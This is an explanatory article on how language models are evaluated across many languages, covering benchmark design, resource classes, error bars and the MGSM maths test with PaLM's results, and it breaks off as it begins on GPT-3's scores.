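# Evaluating Language Models on Reasoning, Parsing and Writing in Many Languages

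## What does it mean to test a language model in many languages?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models answer questions, translate, write code and hold conversations. Researchers measure how well a model does one of these tasks with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the outputs.

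Language models learn mostly from English text. English made up 78% of the training text of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and Swahili made up 0.005%, according to *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). A good score on an English benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the same model works for someone who writes in Swahili. Multilingual evaluation is meant to measure this by testing the model in many languages.

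### Picking an answer and producing one

In a discriminative task, the answer comes from a fixed set, such as class labels or the options of a multiple-choice question. Belebele, a reading test from Meta, is an example. One of its passages is about how most insects can fold their wings back along the body, which lets them fit into more small places to hide from predators. The question is what this increases: food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates or flight speed. The model only has to pick the second option. Scoring is easy, but random guessing gets 25% right on average.

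In a generative task the model must produce the answer itself. In an example from the paper that introduced MGSM, a test of grade-school maths problems in several languages, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the model must work out how many he has now. The answer is 11, but there are no options to choose from, and the model may give the number within several sentences of working. Scoring then requires a rule for finding the final answer in that text, a step known as answer extraction. A number is about the easiest answer to score, and other generative tasks, such as writing summaries, essays and database queries, are harder.

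A model can do well at discriminative tasks, such as labeling a text, and badly at generative ones, such as writing a text. *MELABenchv1* (2025), a set of tests for Maltese, averages each model's scores separately for the two kinds. Many models scored near zero on the generative tasks, but on the discriminative tasks more of them could compete with small models trained for the purpose. The ability to label a Maltese text is evidently poor evidence of the ability to write one. The size of the gap between a model's two averages means little, though, because they use different scoring rules.

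### What goes into the prompt

The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). A solved example in the prompt is called an exemplar. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms zero-shot for no exemplars, one-shot for one, and few-shot for as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. An "8-shot" test gives the model eight exemplars. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot.

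In a multilingual test, a Thai question can follow Thai exemplars, English exemplars or a mixture, and the choice can change the score. Reports do not always use the same test settings. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found that developers publishing MGSM results vary the number of exemplars and sometimes define new scoring criteria.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For the tennis ball question, the chain would be "Roger started with 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11." If the question is in German, the steps can be in German (native reasoning) or in English (English reasoning). Exemplars with worked steps can prompt a model to write a chain of thought. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) describes how adding "Let's think step by step" to the question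 is enough to do this without exemplars.

Exemplars matter less than they used to. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that exemplars with worked steps are largely ineffective for current open-source models, which reason step by step without them. This makes it harder to compare MGSM results over time, since the 2022 results mostly come from prompts with six exemplars and many recent ones come from prompts with none.

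### High-resource and low-resource languages

Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million. But when *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compared the two languages, Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The two main catalogues of language data listed 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali. A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training models, and a low-resource language has little of either. Labelled data is text that people have marked with the right answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative.

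Joshi and colleagues turned this into a scale of six classes. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in the two catalogues. They counted whole datasets because different tasks need very different amounts of data. Translation systems need millions of examples, while question answering needs about a hundred thousand.

| Class | Data available in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
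|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | virtually none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | a small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish, Swahili | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew, Bengali | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | a great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
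| 5 | a great deal of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Dahalo, spoken in Kenya, ranks lowest and English ranks highest. Nearly nine in ten of the languages counted are in class 0, the bottom class.

Not every paper that uses the term "low-resource" follows this scale. The MGSM paper sets the threshold at 0.1% of a model's training text, which puts Japanese (0.38%) above it and Thai (0.04%) below. Kreutzer and colleagues sort European languages by number of speakers in one of their analyses, so Polish ranks high and Danish low. Two papers on "low-resource languages" may therefore cover different languages, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing them.

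### Parallel benchmarks and the language gap

Suppose a model scores 85% on a reading test in French and 60% on a different one in Swahili. The model may be worse at Swahili, or the Swahili test may be harder. A parallel benchmark has the same items in every language, which removes that doubt, at least in principle.

Most parallel benchmarks start from an English test and translate it. Belebele has 900 questions in 122 language variants (115 languages, a few of them in two scripts). In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) explain that they wrote the questions in English and had people translate them because this makes the items much more similar across languages, so that scores can be compared directly. They accepted that keeping close to the English can produce "translationese", wording that is correct but that no native speaker would choose.

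Testing a model in many languages sometimes means discarding test items. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) combines existing tests, some of which have been only partly translated from English into African languages. It cuts every other language down to the rows that the African versions cover.

On parallel items, the language gap is accuracy in English minus accuracy in the other language. It is measured in percentage points because "a 10% drop" could mean a fall from 50% to 40% or from 50% to 45%. A negative gap means that the model did better in the other language. An ideal model would have no gap. *The Multilingual Mind* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls this property consistency, which requires that premises with the same meaning lead to the same conclusion in any language.

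Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, scored 90.9% on Belebele in English after reading five English examples. It averaged 47.7% over the other language variants, on a test where guessing earns 25%, though it passed 70% in about a quarter of the variants. *MuBench* (2025), a parallel benchmark in 61 languages, shows a persistent gap between English and low-resource languages that does not consistently narrow as models grow.

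Translation sometimes changes the difficulty of an item, although all of this assumes that it doesn't. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found such changes when they checked the translations in MGSM for *Mind the Gap... or Not?*.

### How uncertain a score is

MGSM has 250 questions in each language. Another 250 of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, even for the same model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. The usual measure of that distance is the standard error. For *n* items, each simply right or wrong, with a share *p* right, it is

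$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 90% on a 250-item test, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 250), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.7 points, on either side, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from 86.3% to 93.7%. Each item is worth 0.4 points, so the margin on each side is about nine questions.

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With Belebele's 900 questions, the margin falls to 2.0 points at the same accuracy. It also depends on the score, and at 50% on a 250-item test it is 6.2 points. The formula covers only random error from the choice of questions, not errors from mistranslated questions or faulty scoring rules.

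The simple formula also breaks down near the top of the scale. If a model gets all 250 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this flaw in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. By their condition, the interval on a 250-item test extends past 100% once the score exceeds about 98.5%. Strong models do score this high. On a corrected version of MGSM, Peter and colleagues recorded 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in German, Japanese and Thai. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula but always stays between 0 and 100%. It gives 98.5% to 100% for 250 right out of 250, and 85.7% to 93.1% for 225 out of 250, which is close to the simple formula's result.

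### Why the same items help

A language gap is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. In an invented example, a model gets 235 of 250 questions right in English and 225 in Swahili, a gap of 4 points. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.7 to 8.7 points. That interval includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

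The questions are the same in each language, and a problem that is hard in English is usually hard in Swahili as well. A paired comparison, such as McNemar's test, uses this by comparing results item by item. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of models for Yiddish, describes the test for two models, and it works the same way for one model in two languages. The test drops items that the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both, because they don't show which language is harder.

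Suppose a model answers 12 questions correctly only in English and 2 only in Swahili. If language made no difference, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. The paired confidence interval for the accuracy gap runs from 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes zero.

The same totals could also come from 24 questions answered correctly only in English and 14 only in Swahili. The model would then be failing on mostly different questions in the two languages, and pairing the results by question would gain nothing. A split that uneven happens by chance about 14% of the time. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from a table that gives only 94% and 90%, so they need the results for each question to check a small gap.

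Testing many languages at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If tests in ten languages were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the customary 5% threshold would be about 40%. Kreutzer and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction as a remedy, which here means dividing the threshold by ten. At 0.5%, the 12-to-2 split above is no longer significant.

Another mistake is to treat translations of the same question as independent when pooling results across languages. Ten translations of 250 questions make 2,500 rows but only 250 separate problems, so treating the rows as independent makes an average look more precise than it is. On real MGSM results, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when he ignored this and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each question together. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) also keeps translations together, and resamples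 whole questions with all their language versions 1,500 times to estimate its error bars.

Even with pairing, 250 items are too few to detect small differences reliably. In an example with plausible but made-up variances, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. Under the same assumptions, a 250-item test can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Kreutzer and colleagues found that most multilingual generative test sets have fewer than 500 prompts per language, so many of the 2- or 3-point gaps in published tables are too small for those tests to detect reliably.

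## Why have most multilingual benchmarks tested classification and translation?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, sorted 2,024 papers on benchmarks in languages other than English, published from 2021 to 2024, by task type. Of these papers, 66.5% had only discriminative tasks, in which a model picks an answer, 23.5% had only generative tasks, and 10.0% had both.

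The survey started with 370,000 papers from a preprint archive. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, screened the abstracts and removed irrelevant papers. People then checked the rest, and three of the survey's authors recorded each paper's languages, tasks, size, subject area and translation method by hand.

"Multilingual" in this count means "not only in English", so a test in Chinese alone qualifies. Question answering is hard to classify. Wu and colleagues list it among the discriminative tasks in one passage, but in a table of results they put XQuAD, a question-answering test, under the generative ones. Question answering grew quickly after 2023, so classifying it differently could change the percentages noticeably.

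They also left out machine translation datasets, so their count doesn't show how common translation tests are. The evidence for that comes from specialists' remarks. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) wrote in *XTREME*, a suite of tests in 40 languages, that evaluations of general-purpose multilingual models had typically focused on translation and classification. Asai, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) made much the same remark in *BUFFET*, another suite, about models that learn a task from the prompt. Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) point out in *MEGA* that most of the non-English tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, involve translation. None of them counted papers, so the evidence that translation tests are common is weaker than the evidence for classification.

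### Labels are cheap to make and easy to check

In XNLI, one of the most widely used multilingual tests, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "The man is asleep" contradicts "the man is running" in Swahili as well as in English, so professional translators can turn an English test into a Swahili one without anyone labelling the Swahili sentences. A Swahili summarization test, however, needs its own reference summaries, and a translated summary is only one of many that would be acceptable.

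To check how well labels hold up even under machine translation, Hu and colleagues machine-translated the English test sets and compared the scores with those on human translations. On XNLI, the machine-translated version overestimated accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. On XQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a paragraph, it underestimated F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 3.0 points. These differences are small enough for rough comparisons between languages but too large for ranking two similar models.

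Labels attached to particular words are harder to preserve in translation. If the task is to mark every name in a sentence, translation moves the names, and someone has to find them again. For this reason, Ahuja and colleagues did not translate the test items into English for word-labelling tasks or for questions whose answers appear in a passage.

Easy translation can explain only part of the imbalance, however, because 61.4% of the benchmarks Wu and colleagues counted involved no translation. A more general explanation is that labels are quick to produce in any language. Ruder, Clark and colleagues (2023) estimate in *XTREME-UP*, a suite for languages with little data, that a trained annotator needs 0.3 minutes to mark the names in a sentence and 4 minutes to translate one. Writing a summary would presumably take longer still, because the annotator must first read a whole article.

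Classification is also easier to score, because a label is right or wrong and accuracy means the same thing in Finnish as in English. Scores for free text usually measure overlap with a reference. Matching whole words is unfair to languages in which one word has many forms, because a model gets no credit for a word with a slightly different ending. Ruder and colleagues used character-based measures to reduce this problem.

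Tests also cost more to run in some languages than in others. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ahuja and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 models split Malayalam and Tamil words into about ten tokens each. Since companies charge by the token, a long answer in Tamil cost much more than the same answer in English, while a one-word English label cost the same whichever language was being tested.

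### The models of the time didn't write

The best-known multilingual models of 2018 to 2020 were encoders, which read a whole sentence and turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. To get answers, researchers add a small layer that converts those numbers into labels, then train the model on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The model outputs labels and never writes a sentence. Two examples are multilingual BERT, which Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages by hiding words and having the model fill them in, and XLM-R, which was trained on web text in 100 languages.

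XTREME was made for these models, and the second E in its name stands for "Encoders". Its nine tasks fall into a few groups:

- XNLI and PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, call for one label per item.
- Two tasks call for a label on every word, either its part of speech (one of 17) or whether it belongs to a name.
- XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA call for an answer copied from a passage.
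- BUCC and Tatoeba call for finding a sentence's translation among many candidates.

None of these tasks requires the model to compose text. Researchers typically fine-tuned a model on English examples (392,702 sentence pairs for XNLI) and then tested it in the other languages. Hu and colleagues called this zero-shot because the model had seen no labelled examples in the test language. The term is also used in a different sense, for a prompt without exemplars.

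XTREME also required that each task could be trained on a single graphics processor in less than a day, so that people working on low-resource languages with little money could use the suite. This rule favoured small models and short outputs but didn't forbid generation. XTREME's preference for tasks that covered as many languages as possible probably had at least as much influence. Datasets for labelling parts of speech already existed in 90 languages. Datasets for labelling names existed in 176, because a program had produced the labels from Wikipedia's links. Only those two tasks and Tatoeba covered most of XTREME's 40 languages.

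A shortage of models that could write explains the focus on classification well for 2020 but poorly for later years. *Multilingual Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhu, Supryadi and colleagues (2024), describes an early period of encoders and encoder-decoders, which add a second part that writes text. Encoder-decoders such as mBART and mT5 could already write in many languages by about 2020. After the success of GPT, developers turned to decoder-only models, which are good at generating text. Yet in the count by Wu and colleagues, text classification remained the most common task in every year up to 2024.

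Encoders remain strong at labelling. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, a study of how to train models for low-resource languages, Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoder XLM-R and a much larger decoder, Google's Gemma 2 9B, on English examples. XLM-R scored 57.8 on finding names and Gemma 36.1. On parts of speech they scored 68.9 and 49.1, and on sentence pairs they were close, at 65.5 and 63.3. A decoder is at a disadvantage in labelling words because it can't see the words that come after the one it is labelling. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Gemma, because the researchers had the resources to train only small add-on modules for it, not all of its weights. Still, someone who wants to compare training methods in 65 languages on a small budget has good reason to choose an encoder, and with it a classification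 task.

### Translation data already existed

Translation is a generative task, so the reasons above should apply to it. But it avoids the main cost, because a sentence and its human translation already serve as a question and a reference answer, and the pair can be used in either direction. FLORES-101, a popular test set, consists of sentences from English Wikipedia that people translated into 101 languages, so it offers thousands of language pairs.

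Researchers could reuse such data for other purposes. Tatoeba, a collection of sentence pairs in 122 languages, became a discriminative task in XTREME, where the model only has to pair as many as 1,000 sentences with their English translations. Ruder and colleagues used half of the FLORES-101 development set as training data for their own translation task, and used speech recordings of FLORES sentences to test transcription.

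Other generative tasks lack a resource like this. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they chose classification for their experiments partly because existing generative benchmarks cover few languages. They say question-answering datasets such as TyDiQA, MLQA and MKQA typically cover at most 11, compared with 65 for the classification tests they used. Generative benchmarks for other tasks can cover more. XL-Sum, a 2021 collection of news articles with summaries, covers 44 languages, so generative tests still cover fewer languages than classification tests, but the gap is smaller than the question-answering figure suggests.

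### Early prompting studies kept the old tests

Once models could learn a task from the prompt, researchers could have tested their writing, but at first they mostly used tests from the encoder period. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) introduced XGLM, a family of Meta models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 languages, and evaluated it on five multilingual tasks. Two of these, XNLI and PAWS-X, were already in XTREME. In the other three, the model had to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event, the right ending for a short story, or what a word such as "it" refers to. The non-English versions of all five were translated from English.

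Lin and colleagues could test XGLM without having it write answers. For XNLI, they put each pair of sentences into a template, with "right?" after the first sentence and "Yes", "No" or "Also" before the second. They counted the most probable of the three completed texts, according to the model, as its answer. This method needs no answer extraction and rules out answers outside the set.

With four exemplars, the largest XGLM scored 47.3% on XNLI, where chance is 33.3%, and 66.5% on the story endings, where chance is 50%. The wording of the template mattered more than the exemplars did. On 400 Chinese XNLI items without exemplars, the model scored 48.5% with the English template and 33.5% with a Chinese one written by a native speaker. The second score is no better than chance, and alone it would suggest that XGLM couldn't do the task in Chinese. A fixed set of answers removes one source of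 error from a test, but it doesn't remove the effect of the template's wording.

Translation was the only task in XGLM's main multilingual tests that required the model to generate text. With 32 examples in the prompt, XGLM beat a GPT-3 model of similar size in 171 of 182 translation directions on FLORES-101.

Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners*, turned MTOP from a generative test into a discriminative one. MTOP is a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, each paired with a structured command. The command contains an intent, such as showing an alarm, and slots for details such as the time. Winata and colleagues kept only the intent from each command. They used the English, French, German and Spanish data.

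They wrote a separate prompt for every possible intent. The prompt for showing alarms listed German requests such as "zeige mir meine wecker" ("show me my alarms"), each followed by "true", then requests with other purposes, each followed by "false", and finally the request to be classified. For every intent, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to "true" and "false", then chose the intent with the most confident "true".

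This design had practical reasons. In earlier work, the model had to write "true" or "false" itself and sometimes wrote something else. Models of the time could also read only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once, too few to fit examples of every intent in one prompt.

The largest model they tested, GPT-Neo-J with 6 billion parameters, picked the right intent for 89.7% of English requests, 85.0% of French, 84.2% of Spanish and 81.0% of German. With English exemplars and a test request in another language, it still reached 78% to 82%. Models fully trained on the task scored between 89% and 94%. These scores are high for a model trained mainly on English, but the task was fairly easy. Winata and colleagues report that random guessing scores about 15%, which fits a choice among six or seven labels rather than all 117 of MTOP's intents. Choosing one label is also much easier than writing out the whole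 command.

### What broader suites found

In 2023 three suites added at least some generative tasks. Microsoft researchers built MEGA from 16 datasets in 70 languages. These include seven of XTREME's nine tasks, and only XL-Sum tests summarization. Ahuja and colleagues compared OpenAI's models, given up to eight examples, with older fine-tuned models. The table gives some of the average scores across languages.

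| Test | What the model must do | Measure | GPT-4 | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | pick a cause or effect | accuracy | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| XNLI | pick one of three labels | accuracy | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| PAWS-X | say whether two sentences mean the same | accuracy | 73.0 | 93.2 |
| TyDiQA | answer from a passage | F1 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| PAN-X | label names | F1 | 55.5 | 84.7 |
| XL-Sum | write a summary | ROUGE-L | 19.7 | 28.1 |

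GPT-4 lost on every benchmark in this table except XCOPA, which tests common sense. The result on XL-Sum, the summarization benchmark, is the hardest to interpret. It is scored with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference summary. The winner, mT5, was fine-tuned for this task, and fine-tuning can teach a model the length and style of the references. A good summary that uses different words scores badly, so the 8-point difference doesn't mean that GPT-4 wrote worse summaries.

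GPT-4's scores may also be too high. Ahuja and colleagues asked it to describe each dataset from memory, and it got the languages and format right for most of them, including XNLI and PAWS-X. They concluded that the test items had probably been in its training data.

Translating test items into English before giving them to the model raised GPT-4's accuracy on story endings in Burmese from 77.6% to 93.2%. GPT-4 could evidently do the task but had trouble reading Burmese. Developers can use this method for any test whose answer is a label, but if a user wants a text in Burmese, a person or model still has to write it.

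BUFFET covers 54 languages with 15 datasets. Two of them require the model to generate text, either a summary (XL-Sum) or a question that fits a given passage and answer. Asai and colleagues gave every model the same exemplars because they found that the choice changes scores a lot. They compared ChatGPT with mT5-base, which has only 580 million parameters and was fine-tuned on English data and a few examples in the test language.

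Asai and colleagues emphasise that ChatGPT often did worse than the small model. It scored 68.6% against 77.8% on PAWS-X, and barely above chance on sentence pairs in Aymara, an indigenous language of South America. But on the smaller version of the suite, the only one on which they ran ChatGPT, it did slightly better on average, scoring 64.6 against 61.2 on classification and question answering, and 13.3 against 12.2 on generation. The small model was better at some tasks and in languages with little data, while ChatGPT was much better at other tasks, such as writing questions, where it scored 21.2 against 12.5.

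ChatGPT's result on XL-Sum shows how a generative score can mislead. With English instructions, ChatGPT scored 5.4, less than half of mT5's 11.8. Asai and colleagues found that many of its outputs were correct summaries written in English, so they shared almost no words with references in other languages. When the instructions were in the language of the article, the score rose to 11.4. Answering in the wrong language is a real failure for a user who can't read English, but it is different from failing to understand the article, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

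Of the suites, XTREME-UP moves furthest from classification. Ruder and colleagues criticised earlier suites for choosing tasks because data were available, whether or not the tasks were useful to speakers. They chose nine tasks people meet in daily life, including transcribing speech, reading scanned pages, completing a half-typed word, converting between scripts and translating. The suite covers 88 languages from classes 1 to 3 on the scale of Joshi and colleagues. For each task and language, it provides no more training data than people could produce in eight hours.

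They compared models trained on this small amount of data with Flan-PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter Google model that was given five examples and no further training.

| Task | Measure | ByT5, fine-tuned | Flan-PaLM, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | character overlap (chrF) | 26.9 | 32.1 |
| Question answering | F1 | 71.4 | 22.9 |
| Labelling names | F1 | 84.0 | 12.9 |
| Completing words | right word among three guesses | 27.6 | 0.0 |
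| Turning requests into commands | exact match | 37.5 | 0.1 |

Flan-PaLM did better than ByT5 only on translation, even though ByT5 has only 580 million parameters. Ruder and colleagues think that Flan-PaLM's training text contained translations. XTREME-UP's test of commands builds on MTOP, as does the 2021 test by Winata and colleagues. In the 2021 test, a 6-billion-parameter model chose from a short list of intents and got more than 80% right, whereas Flan-PaLM, which is ten times larger, had to write the entire command and got almost nothing right. The change of task isn't the only cause, because XTREME-UP also tests different languages, such as Zulu and Amharic. A better prompt might also have helped, since Flan-PaLM had only one set of instructions and examples for each task and language.

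### Exemplars and the format of answers

In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how much of a low generative score comes from the form of the answer. They tested five models on nine datasets covering 56 languages. Six datasets were for classification, two asked for answers from a passage and one was for translation. Each model received zero, two, four or eight exemplars, always in the language of the test item.

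Exemplars helped on the generative tasks, and the first two to four provided most of the benefit. Results on classification were mixed. With four exemplars, for example, Llama 2's score on PAWS-X rose by 2.3 points in Japanese and fell by 10.3 points in English.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the answers in the exemplars with random ones. This made little difference on classification, where Llama 2 lost only about 1 point on XNLI. On XQuAD, however, Llama 2 lost 26.7 points and GPT-4 lost 9.6. This may be because exemplars teach the model how to do the task, or because they mostly show it what an answer should look like.

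To find out, they added instructions about the answer format to the prompt. Chat models often begin with a phrase such as "Sure! I can help you with that", which automatic scoring counts as part of the answer. With the instructions and four correct exemplars, GPT-4's score on XQuAD rose from 73.2 to 79.3. With random answers in the exemplars it scored 79.8, so the correct answers no longer helped. For GPT-3.5, the loss from random answers shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3, but for Llama 2-Chat it hardly changed (5.9 and 5.2). Llama 2-Chat apparently needed the exemplars for more than the format, unlike the two stronger models.

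A few words about format therefore raised GPT-4's score on a generative test by 6 points, more than many of the differences between models in benchmark tables. This is a reason for caution with generative results from 2023, since most come from a single prompt per task. It also helps explain why tests that ask a model to pick a label appealed to researchers who wanted comparable numbers.

### Has the balance shifted?

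The table below sorts the datasets in each suite by what the model must output. Word labels and matching tasks count as labels, and the last column includes translation, transcription and structured commands.

| Suite or study | Languages | Labels or options | Answer from a passage | Text the model must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME (2020) | 40 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| MEGA (2023) | 70 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
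| BUFFET (2023) | 54 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| XTREME-UP (2023) | 88 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | 56 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Only XTREME-UP has mostly generative tasks, which it achieved by collecting new data for several of them. The other benchmarks added one or two generative datasets to older tests.

The count by Wu and colleagues ends in December 2024, and only a new count using the same rules could show how much the percentages have changed since. A lack of generative benchmarks for many low-resource languages still seemed to constrain research in September 2026, when Nguyen and colleagues listed it among the limitations of their study, along with shortages of computing power and of speakers who could judge the outputs. Researchers who need 65 languages still use tasks scored against labels, so their results are weak evidence of how well models write in those languages.

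Generative tests are not automatically better. Wu and colleagues compared how eight benchmarks rank 30 models with how people rank them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two replies. They did this in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. MGSM, which is generative, agreed well with the votes, at 0.71 to 0.86, but so did ARC, a multiple-choice test of science questions, at 0.74 to 0.82. XQuAD, also generative, agreed least, at 0.11 to 0.30, below XNLI, which has three labels, at 0.23 to 0.59. In this comparison, the subject of a test mattered more than whether the model picked its answer or produced it.

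## How does the MGSM maths test work, and what did it first show?

MGSM, short for Multilingual Grade School Math, tests whether language models can solve multi-step maths problems in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Shi and colleagues, a team from Google and three American research institutions, introduced it in 2022 in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* and tried it on PaLM and GPT-3. To their knowledge, it was the first multilingual test of arithmetic reasoning.

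### How the team built it

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of English school maths problems with written solutions. Shi and colleagues took the first 250 problems on its official test list, each of which needs two to eight steps to solve. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns per day. She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell, so she earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

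Professional translators then put the 250 problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Five of these languages are Indo-European, and the other five each belong to a different family. With the English originals, the test has 2,750 items. The translators kept the American setting, so Janet still earns US dollars in the German version.

All the translators were native speakers of the target language with at least two years of professional experience, and they signed a declaration that they wouldn't use machine translation. The agency sent a random sample to a second translator for checking and compared the texts with the output of popular translation programs. Thai had five translators, Russian three, and Chinese and German two each. The other six languages had only one each, so one person's habits and mistakes could affect all 250 items.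 Peter and colleagues later found errors in some translations.

Answers are in Arabic numerals (0 to 9) in all languages, although Bengali, Telugu and Thai also have their own digits. A program can therefore score the answers the same way for all of them, but MGSM doesn't test whether a model can handle the local digits.

### Four ways to pose the same problem

Shi and colleagues tested the models under four conditions. The table shows each condition for the German version of the problem about Roger's tennis balls, which ends "Wie viele Tennisbälle hat er jetzt?" ("How many tennis balls does he have now?").

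| Condition | Question the model reads | What the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | in German | only the answer, 11 |
| Native reasoning | in German | the steps in German, then 11 |
| English reasoning | in German | the steps in English, then 11 |
| Translation first | in English, from Google Translate | the steps in English, then 11 |

The examples at the start of the prompt show the model which form to use. For native reasoning, the solution to Roger's problem begins "Roger begann mit 5 Bällen" ("Roger started with 5 balls") and ends "Die Antwort ist 11" ("The answer is 11"). The closing sentence also makes the answer easier to extract, because the model learns to put its final number there.

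Comparing the conditions gives a rough idea of where a model loses points. With native reasoning, it has to read German and write out the maths in German. With English reasoning, it has to read German but writes out the maths in English. With translation first, it never sees any German, but Google Translate's mistakes may lower its score. For English questions these three conditions are identical, so each model has a single English score with reasoning.

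### What PaLM scored

The table gives the results for PaLM-540B, the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters (weights). Each prompt had six examples in the language of the question, except in the last condition, which used their English translations.

| Language | Share of PaLM's training text (%) | Direct answer | Native reasoning | English reasoning | Translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
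| English | 78.0 | 22.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 18.8 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 57.2 |
| French | 3.3 | 19.6 | 46.4 | 51.2 | 55.2 |
| Spanish | 2.1 | 20.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| Russian | 0.53 | 22.0 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 55.6 |
| Japanese | 0.38 | 16.0 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 50.0 |
| Thai | 0.04 | 16.8 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Telugu | 0.02 | 17.6 | 45.6 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
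| Bengali | 0.006 | 17.2 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Swahili | 0.005 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 44.4 | 51.2 |
| Average | | 18.6 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

When PaLM answered without writing out its reasoning, it solved fewer than one problem in five, and its scores differed little between languages, with a gap of 6.4 points between English and Swahili. Writing out the reasoning in the language of the problem raised the English score by about 40 points and the Swahili score by about 20, so the gap grew to 27.2 points. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model does poorly in all of them.

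Reasoning in English scored higher than reasoning in the language of the question in eight of the ten languages, and lower in Chinese and Thai. The difference was more than 6 points, about the margin of error of a single score at this level, only in Russian, Japanese and Swahili. Shi and colleagues recommended English reasoning as a baseline for future work, and other researchers have since tested this advice on newer models.

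Translating the problems into English before giving them to PaLM produced the best average score, but it didn't bring the other languages up to the English score. On the Telugu problems PaLM scored 49.6%, 12.8 points below English. These were the same problems as in the English test, but a person had translated them into Telugu and Google Translate had translated them back. PaLM never read or wrote Telugu, so the lost points must come from the two translations or from chance.

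### GPT-3 had trouble reading the questions

GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) did much worse than PaLM in every condition except the one where problems were first translated into English, and there it came closer. The averages in the table include English.

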